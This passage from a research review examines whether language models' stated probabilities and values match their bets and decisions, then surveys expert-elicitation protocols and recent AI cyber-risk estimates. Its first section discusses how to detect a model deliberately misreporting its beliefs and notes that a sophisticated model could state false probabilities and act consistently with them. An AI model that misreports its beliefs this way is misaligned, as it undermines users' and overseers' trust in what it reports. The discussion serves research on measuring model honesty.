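The formula also helps with a puzzle from Smolin and Wilder, in which a model gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1, contradicting the probability it stated. If the model refuses every such bet when it puts the event below 70% and accepts every one above, its belief still predicts its choices, and the problem is its threshold. Smolin and Wilder found far fewer such contradictions in the most capable models. Some weaker models seemed to use the same belief in every framing but convert it into choices differently in each.

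A good fit doesn't prove that the hidden number is a probability, though, because a general impression of how ill each patient looks could also put the cases in the same order on all 16 questions.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which works even if nobody knows how the model weighs one kind of mistake against another. If a stated probability includes everything the model knows about a patient's chance of being ill, its decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model's decisions contained information that the 30% left out.

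GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout all failed this test on four medical problems. The failures were mostly small. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% to 6% on average for both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. A second test was whether choices shift steadily in one direction as the stated probability rises, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and problem clearly failed it.

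A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. For example, if it rounds both 27% and 33% to 30%, its decisions can still reflect the difference.

### Betting play money

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They recorded stated confidence and token probabilities, then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts.

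The right side to bet on depends on the difference between the model's probability and the market's. If a model believes that an event is 70% likely and the market says 80%, it should bet on "No", even though "Yes" is more likely. To get the highest average return, it should stake the whole $100. If its goal is instead to maximise the logarithm of its money, which makes large losses especially bad, it should stake

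(0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%,

or $12.50.

Each model bet on the side implied by its own stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Yet most of the models had handled a practice bet on a fair coin well, so they could do the basic task.

Something systematic, not just noise, probably influenced these results. A model betting at random would choose the right side about half the time, and the models tended to choose the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 90%. The prompt stressed that models should bet in line with their beliefs, and a model might take this to mean backing the likelier outcome at any price. In the example above, it would then bet on "Yes" and appear to contradict itself. The coin toss couldn't reveal this misreading, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier.

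The models might also have learned something from the market's forecast, which they saw only when betting. But this can't explain bets on the wrong side. A model that raises its estimate from 70% to 76% after seeing a market price of 80% should still bet on "No".

Pal and colleagues found that better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17 across their experiments, which also tested whether models searched for answers when unsure and defended their answers when challenged.

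The size of a bet could still be a useful sign of confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three predicting models also bet between 1 and 100,000 invented coins on each prediction, at even odds.

| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
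|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 coins | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were more often right, but timing may explain part of this pattern. The models' funds grew from 1 million coins to an average of 6.7 million, so they could afford larger bets in later rounds. Their accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth, as they learned which models were weak. Predicting that four of the models would always be right and the other two always wrong would have scored 86%.

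Todasco's comparison group gave only yes-or-no predictions, so the experiment can't show whether bets track accuracy better than stated probabilities would. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

How closely bets follow stated confidence also varies between models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast football matches and bet on them. The correlation between an agent's confidence and its stake was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude.

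Claude's negative correlation can be rational. By the formula above, someone who gives a team a 30% chance when the market gives it 15% should stake about 18% of her money, while someone who agrees with the market's 80% for a team should stake nothing. Claude put larger sums on long shots that it considered underpriced. These bets tended to lose, and Claude was the only agent to finish with a net loss. This suggests that its forecasts were poor, not that it ignored them.

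These studies show that stakes can be informative about accuracy, but none shows that they are more informative than stated probabilities. A fair comparison would collect both for the same predictions and test which better separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### What models say they value and what they choose

A decision depends on what a model values as well as what it believes. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Researchers can measure both in models.

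Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to rate how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred diagnosis were relative to each other. They also inferred a second set of ratings from the models' diagnoses and stated probabilities, then checked how many decisions each set could explain.

| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it stated | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from its choices |
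|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs had an advantage over the stated costs because the researchers chose them to fit the models' decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to explain by assuming that deferral costs almost nothing. But the stated costs fit the decisions poorly even without that comparison. Random choices among the three options would fit the stated costs about a third of the time, more often than GPT-5's choices did with minimal reasoning.

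The inferred costs also changed when the prompt included the probability the model had stated in an earlier conversation. The models then deferred less, as if deferral had a higher cost. The patient and the model's stated belief were the same, so the costs inferred from one prompt may not describe how the model decides under another.

Other studies compare broader values, such as truthfulness and privacy. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models faced dilemmas where each option favoured some values over others. Choosing to report data honestly, for example, might count as a win for truthfulness over protecting sick children. The researchers ranked each model's values by how often they won, and compared this ranking with the model's answers when it was asked directly which of two values mattered more.

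GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These correlations are better evidence that the rankings were unrelated than that they were opposed, because with only 16 values, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.3.

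In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the gap depends heavily on the response options. They tested 24 models on the same dilemmas, but sometimes let them answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| When models could give a neutral answer | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely, and about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when asked about values directly | Higher for many models, and about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
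| For direct questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

When asked about values directly, models gave neutral answers, such as "depends", at least 48% of the time. Without that option, they had to rank values between which they may have had no preference, and those arbitrary answers weakened the correlation between their stated values and their choices in dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers and leaving them out of the ranking strengthened the correlation when the models still had to make a choice in each dilemma. When they could also be neutral in the dilemmas, too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking from them. The same model can therefore appear more or less consistent depending on whether neutral answers are allowed.

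A choice in a dilemma also reflects the details of the case. Someone may sincerely value honesty above kindness and still tell a small lie to spare a dying relative distress. *Mind the Gap* describes an attempt to make a model's choices match its stated values by including its own ranking of values in the prompt before each dilemma. Agreement often fell, and fell consistently for the Claude models.

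Dilemmas about imaginary people have no consequences for the model, either. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose, and they showed similar preferences across questions and occupational tasks. Even choices with real consequences can be hard to interpret. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) discusses whether the models in its experiments were just collecting as many coins as they could, without weighing them against content they preferred. The researchers thought this unlikely because the models made different choices, though models might also differ in how well they collect coins.

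In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

### What a mismatch can mean

Calling a model insincere implies that it has one estimate and deliberately reports another. A model's decisions can also contradict its stated probabilities for several more ordinary reasons, which produce different patterns that researchers can look for.

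| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Contradictions mostly close to the threshold | Repeat each question and vary the threshold |
| Caution | Too willing to insure, too reluctant to bet | Compare framings in which caution favours opposite choices |
| Misreading | Contradictions mostly in one framing | Use equivalent framings and simple cases with obvious answers |
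| Sensitivity to context | Probability changes once costs appear | Ask for the probability before the decision and again with it |

Noise matters most when a researcher asks for the probability and the decision separately. Suppose a model's estimates are normally distributed, with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 31% of the estimates will fall below a 20% threshold, but only about 2% will fall below a 5% threshold. Frequent contradictions far from the threshold therefore need another explanation. Noise is also a weak explanation when the probability and the choice appear in the same reply, as they did in the training study.

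Risk aversion, which also distorts people's bets, raises the probability implied by a model's insurance choices and lowers the one implied by its bets. Suppose a model says an event has a 35% chance of happening. It will pay up to 200 to insure against losing 500 if the event happens, as though the probability were 40%, but it will bet on the event only if the bet would be worthwhile at 30%. Risk aversion explains both choices, and the stated 35% may be accurate. If the model instead insures and bets as though the probability were 15%, risk aversion alone doesn't explain its choices, because it would have made the two implied probabilities differ.

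Caution may explain some of the contradictions in the training study. When the prompt allowed no reasoning, only the two ratio framings included an instruction to choose by average cost or reward, so a model could decline a risky bet in the other framings without disobeying any instruction. Separate error rates for insurance and bets would show how much caution contributed.

Even a model that states 35% but consistently acts as if the probability were 15% may not be lying, because mentioning the costs could have changed its estimate. Asking for the probability again in the same reply as the decision would show whether it had. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that such a model is lying. It found that models' actions didn't fully match either their stated beliefs or the estimates that probes read from their activations. If the models were concealing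 their real estimates, their actions should have followed the internal ones, unless the probes missed the information that determined those actions.

To test for deliberate misreporting, a researcher could give a model a reason to state a low probability, such as a user who hopes to hear that a product is safe. If the stated probability fell but the model's choices stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence of deliberate misreporting than a mismatch alone, though it could still reflect a habit of agreeing with users. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could also report a false probability and choose its actions to match, so consistency doesn't prove sincerity.

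## Protocols for eliciting expert forecasts and risk estimates

Organisations that need a probability for something rare or new, such as an accident at a nuclear plant, usually question several experts. An elicitation protocol is a procedure for doing this, from briefing the experts to combining their answers. It has to allow for experts who misunderstand the question, defer to a famous colleague, give ranges that are too narrow or disagree with each other. The main protocols differ in which of these problems they are designed to address.

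### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Every expert receives the same briefing and writes down an estimate, with reasons, before hearing from the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers, repeating the process until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with an eminent one.

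The method is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took years and involved several hundred experts.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is designed to produce a single probability distribution for an uncertain quantity. The experts first make individual judgements, then settle on a distribution for the whole group in a discussion led by a facilitator. An analyst can use that distribution in a larger calculation without choosing a formula to combine the experts' opinions. But readers can't see how far apart the experts were at the start unless the final report also includes their individual judgements.

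IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make new private estimates, which the organiser combines mathematically. The protocol also uses the four-step question to reduce overconfidence in ranges. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, explain that the discussion is meant to share evidence, test people's reasoning and check whether they have understood the question in the same way, rather than to reach consensus. They cite work by Hanea and colleagues in which the procedure made answers more accurate.

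People's second estimates may be better than their first because discussion helped or because they thought about the question again. Comparing them with a group that answers twice without discussion would separate the two effects.

### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives an expert with a poor record as much weight as one with an excellent record. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or will learn them during the study, but the experts don't.

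For each test question, an expert typically gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest. The size of the mismatch is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in band *i*, and sᵢ is the share that did. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. An expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Her weight is proportional to

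calibration score × information score.

The following table compares two invented experts.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bands | 2, 9, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Share of 90% ranges that contained the truth | 85% | 70% |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Share of the total weight | 81% | 19% |

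A gets about four times as much weight as B because B's narrow ranges, which would be more useful if they were right, miss so often. If A puts the chance of an accident at 10% and B puts it at 40%, the weighted estimate is about 16%, compared with 25% for a simple average. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore anyone below it. With a suitable minimum, experts do best in the long run by stating their true beliefs.

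The test questions have shown that many experts are poorly calibrated. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. Yet 25 of the 33 panels included at least one expert with an acceptable score. Reputation is a poor way to identify these experts. In the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings correlated negatively with performance, and weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them worked about as well as weighting them equally.

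Cooke's weights gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in three, and averaging the experts' quantiles in four. Averaging quantiles is a popular shortcut, but it can give very poor results. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 10 and another's is 20 to 30, the average range is 10 to 20, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. The shortcut produced significantly miscalibrated results in 18 of the 33 studies.

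The figure of 26 out of 33 overstates how well Cooke's weights perform, because analysts calculated the weights from the same questions they used for the comparison. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights with some of the test questions and comparing the methods on the rest. The weights' advantage in calibration shrinks under this test, but an analysis that used every possible split of the questions found that they still did better than equal weights.

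Researchers disagree about how much such comparisons can prove with so few questions. Suppose a panel has answered ten and the analyst uses five to set the weights. An expert whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated still has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five, so the weights will partly reflect luck. If the analyst uses eight, the weights will be more reliable, but only two questions will remain for comparing the methods. Some researchers recommend using 80% of the questions to set the weights, as a compromise. Practitioners of the classical model also produced nearly all the data from real studies, so independent tests would be valuable. Even if one method does better in a fair test, it is uncertain whether people who are good at questions with known answers are also good at forecasting the year 2100.

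### Agreement between experts and within one expert

Experts' answers often move closer together after discussion, but this can happen without making the panel's average any more accurate. Suppose three experts say 10%, 20% and 60%, and each then moves halfway towards the average of 30%, giving 20%, 25% and 45%. The spread has halved, but the average is still 30%.

Discussion can also lead different groups to agree on different answers. Murray and colleagues' study split cybersecurity experts into two groups and asked how much AI models of various abilities would help criminals create malware. On the first question, the four experts in one group narrowed their estimates from 27–35% to 28–29%. But the two groups came to interpret the evidence differently, and over all five questions their average estimates were 16.6 percentage points apart, according to Lorenz and Fritz. An organiser who ran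 only one group would have seen experts largely agreeing, with no sign that another group would disagree.

Coherence correction adjusts an expert's probabilities so that they are consistent with each other. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that a treaty will pass and a 50% chance that it won't. The correction can replace these with 60% and 40%, the closest pair by squared distance that adds up to 100%.

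| | Total Brier penalty if the treaty passes | Total Brier penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers (70% and 50%) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Corrected answers (60% and 40%) | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, moving it to the nearest set that obeys them lowers the total penalty for inaccuracy whatever happens. Every possible outcome can be written as a set of zeros and ones that obeys the rules, and the move brings the forecast closer to all of these sets. An analyst can therefore make a forecast more accurate without knowing anything about the subject.

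But the guarantee covers only the total. If the treaty passes, the original 70% was a better forecast than the corrected 60%. The correction also doesn't change answers that are consistent but wrong, such as a 95% chance that a treaty passes and a 5% chance that it fails, when it has little chance of passing. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on another, the correction gives 2.5%, which could still be thousands of times too high.

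Coherence checks can also reveal whether experts' advice depends on how a choice is presented. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the example of an asteroid-monitoring system that costs $10 billion a year. An organiser could describe it to some forecasters as an existing programme and to others as one of several new options. If the forecasters' only goal is to save as many lives as possible, the description they read shouldn't affect how they rank the system.

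### A thousand probabilities from two doctors

A protocol that works for eliciting ten probabilities may be impractical for a thousand. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) describe building a computer model to help a Dutch hospital choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The model needed almost 3,000 probabilities, about a thousand of them for the part that works out how far the cancer has spread. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and neither patient records nor published research could supply the numbers, so they had to come from two cancer specialists who had little experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

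The researchers spent more than a year, on and off, trying established methods without success.

| Format | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Questions in mathematical notation, with a line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 | The specialists struggled with the notation and found that the line gave them too little guidance. When they marked several answers on one line, they tended to space them attractively. |
| Frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would have a certain symptom | They found it hard or impossible to picture 100 patients with such a rare combination of characteristics. |
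| Choices between lotteries | The situations were often rare or unethical and so hard to imagine, and each probability took too long. |

The problem these doctors had with frequencies shows a limit to the advice to ask for them. Counts help people combine numbers they already have, but the doctors had never seen a hundred such patients to count.

The researchers then designed a new format that described each case in ordinary language and asked, for example, how likely it was that a tumour of a certain shape and length had grown into a particular layer of the oesophagus. Beside the question was a vertical scale with both numbers and words. The researchers had placed the words by asking other people which ones they used and how far apart the meanings were. "Probable" was at about 85%, "expected" at 75%, "uncertain" at 25% and "improbable" at 15%. Questions about the same set of possibilities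 were on consecutive sheets, so the specialists could answer the easiest first and divide what was left of the 100% among the others.

As a shortcut, the specialists might give the probabilities that one type of tumour had reached each of four depths, then say that patients with another type were "10% worse off". The researchers took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth except the deepest would move one level deeper. If the first type had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the second would have 36%, 31%, 21% and 12%.

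The specialists could now give 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, and they finished this part of the model in two months. They found the method much easier than anything they had used before. The researchers did most of the work, spending about ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview.

The resulting model correctly identified which of six disease stages was recorded for 94 of 155 patients (61%). This is encouraging for rough first estimates, but it doesn't show that the scale made the estimates more accurate, because the specialists never estimated the full set of probabilities in another format. Their earlier practice may also have helped. The patient records were incomplete and inconsistent, so even as a measure of the model's accuracy, 61% is uncertain.

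The numbers on the scale prevented one misunderstanding. Both specialists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, but with only words on the scale, they would have seemed to mean about 15%. The scale would be less suitable for very rare disasters, because it has little room near 0% and most answers were multiples of 5%.

### Rewards when the answer won't be known

The Brier score and the binarized scoring rule both need an outcome, so they can't reward a forecast about 2100 today. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends a version in which the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median.

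Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why this could encourage honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write 0 without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and they expect anyone who does it to reach the same number, they can win only by doing the work themselves.

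In a more general version, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. The best report is

[α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others] / (α + π),

where α is how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is how much she gains from matching the others. If she thinks the others are as well informed as she is and have no bias, she expects their average to equal her own estimate, so she reports it. But if she believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares twice as much about matching as about being right, her best report is 6%.

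Choosing forecasters with good records makes them less likely to expect each other to be biased. A forecaster may also ignore good evidence because she doubts that the other team has seen it, and large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Both remedies are weaker when forecasters can see publicly that the two groups disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A superforecaster who knew this and was paid for matching the experts would have a good reason to report a higher probability than she believed.

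In their main test, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the next few weeks, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Everyone gave five percentiles for each answer. One group competed for prizes for the forecasts closest to the outcomes, another competed for prizes for those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the prizes were random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, where 0 is the average for the random-prize group and lower is better.

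| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the middle estimates. It did slightly but significantly worse across all five percentiles, but that measure is misleading because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome. If a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as her five percentiles for a temperature that turns out to be 75, her penalty is 1,125. If she had entered 80 degrees five times, it would have been 125. The measure therefore penalizes people for admitting they are unsure, and a worse result on it doesn't necessarily mean worse forecasts.

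The experiment is good evidence that people try hard when they have to predict what skilled forecasters will say. It is weaker evidence about the intended use, because participants predicted a panel of superforecasters rather than each other, and the questions resolved within a month.

In a second study, closer to that use, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated in August 2020 how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams' rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

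Nobody can check the forecasts about policies that the government never adopted, but the same people also forecast deaths without any sudden change in policy. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. This shows that skilled forecasters working under this rule can share a large error, though it doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong. In their later report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions". They also suggest asking forecasters for their own view as well as their prediction of the other team's, which would keep researchers from presenting that prediction as a probability of the event.

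The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Respondents give their own answer and estimate what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

and respondents also earn more for accurate predictions. Suppose the evidence for some danger is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, 80% of experts will privately consider the danger serious, and if it is weak, 40% will. The experts know these figures but don't know which case they are in. If they all answer honestly, the scores are:

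| Evidence | Share saying "serious" | Average prediction of that share | Score for "serious" | Score for "not serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 63% | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| Weak | 40% | 56% | −0.34 | +0.34 |

An expert who considers the danger serious has a reason to think the evidence is strong, because twice as many experts hold that opinion when the evidence is strong as when it is weak. She puts the chance of strong evidence at two thirds, so she expects to score +0.05 for saying "serious" and −0.28 for saying "not serious". An expert who doesn't consider the danger serious puts the chance of weak evidence at 75%, so he expects −0.19 for "serious" and +0.11 for "not serious". Both expect to score higher by telling the truth, as long as they expect the others to tell the truth too.

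The argument assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions depend on the evidence, which may not hold for a new technology. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But the method can reward only honesty, so if every expert has relied on the same faulty study, they can all report their beliefs truthfully and still be wrong.

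### Recent estimates of AI risk

In the malware study, Murray and colleagues wanted to use the results of AI tests to estimate real danger. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would succeed in creating malware. The experts knew that other forecasters had put the probability at 25% without AI.

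The experts' estimates implied that the AI models of the time raised the probability to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The higher range reflects the split between the two groups. One group thought a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought that tidy exercises reveal little about real attacks, which are messier.

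The study was small, and its format may have affected the estimates. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two of them because they had misread what was being asked. Others wondered whether "can solve" meant once or reliably. Everyone saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some said afterwards that this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Murray and colleagues report no test of a different order, starting figure or wording, so it isn't clear how much of the upward trend came from the order.

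Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a more ambitious approach. They estimate the annual damage from a type of attack by combining four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Errors in the factors multiply. If the question format makes experts overestimate each factor by 50%, the total will be about five times too high. The researchers tried to reduce errors by giving experts calibration exercises and carefully worded questions, and by having superforecasters challenge their reasoning during the discussion.

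*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind. Nine experts supplied estimates for one of them, and the researchers also used language models as stand-in experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of this difference is expected, because a probability of 25% can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The language models gave probabilities similar to the human experts', but they often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities and expressed less uncertainty. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact results yet.

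In a consistency check, a language model standing in for experts gave similar estimates of how much an AI system would help attackers whether it saw the system's results on Cybench or on another test of similar skills. The estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The check varied the evidence, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would change with the scale or wording of the question.

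Lorenz and Fritz tested language models as stand-ins for experts, using questions with known answers. They gave each model five roles, such as malware specialist and intelligence analyst, and asked the resulting panel to predict how well AI systems had done on three sets of cybersecurity tests. The average errors for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while predicting the average score of the other systems gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. This is strong evidence that the panels could predict test results, but they may still be poor at predicting how criminals would use AI systems. The panels' ranges also contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

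Lorenz and Fritz reran the human experts' ransomware study with models playing the experts, and added a round of feedback. When the same model played different roles, its estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after. When different models played the same role, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Agreement among five "experts" played by one model may therefore reflect little more than the fact that they share a model, and comparing several models gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

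The same rerun included the clearest format check in these studies, which clarified a question about the size of ransoms. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. In each panel, four of the five roles multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average across all victims, although the question was meant to cover only payments actually made. When Lorenz and Fritz stated this explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while Claude's ranged from close to the human median to 1.7 times as high.

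The apparent disagreement about risk was mostly a disagreement about what the question meant. But the researchers noticed this only because they had human answers for comparison, and they reworded only the question where the answers looked wrong. A stricter check would reword every question, including those where people and models already agreed. This would be easy with language models, because each version can go to a fresh panel that hasn't seen the others.

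| Design | Gap it addresses | Evidence | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Deference to colleagues and unshared evidence | Answers converge, which doesn't by itself show accuracy | Whether separate panels converge on the same answer |
| SHELF | Several opinions where the user needs one distribution | The group agrees by design | Whether the agreed distribution is more accurate than an average of the private ones |
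| IDEA | Misunderstood questions and narrow ranges | Earlier research found accuracy gains, but two groups in the malware study diverged | Effects of question order and starting figures in AI-risk studies |
| Cooke's classical model | Experts who differ in skill | Better than equal weights in cross-validation, though the size of the advantage is disputed | Whether skill on test questions carries over to distant or unprecedented events |
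| Coherence correction | Contradictions within one person's answers | Mathematically certain to reduce the total Brier penalty | How much it helps with very small probabilities |
| Text with a scale of numbers and words | Experts who struggle with notation, frequencies or lotteries | Fast and comfortable for two specialists, whose model staged 61% of patients correctly | Accuracy compared with another format |
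| Reciprocal scoring | No outcome to score | Matched ordinary scoring on middle estimates for short-term questions | Accuracy on long-term questions, where forecasters may share an error |
| Bayesian truth serum | No outcome to score, and a temptation to misreport | Honest answers can be an equilibrium, and surveys found more honesty | Whether experts on new risks meet its assumptions |
| Panels of language models | Cost and delay | Accurate on AI test results and close to human experts on many probabilities | Reliability on real-world harm, and under systematic changes of format |
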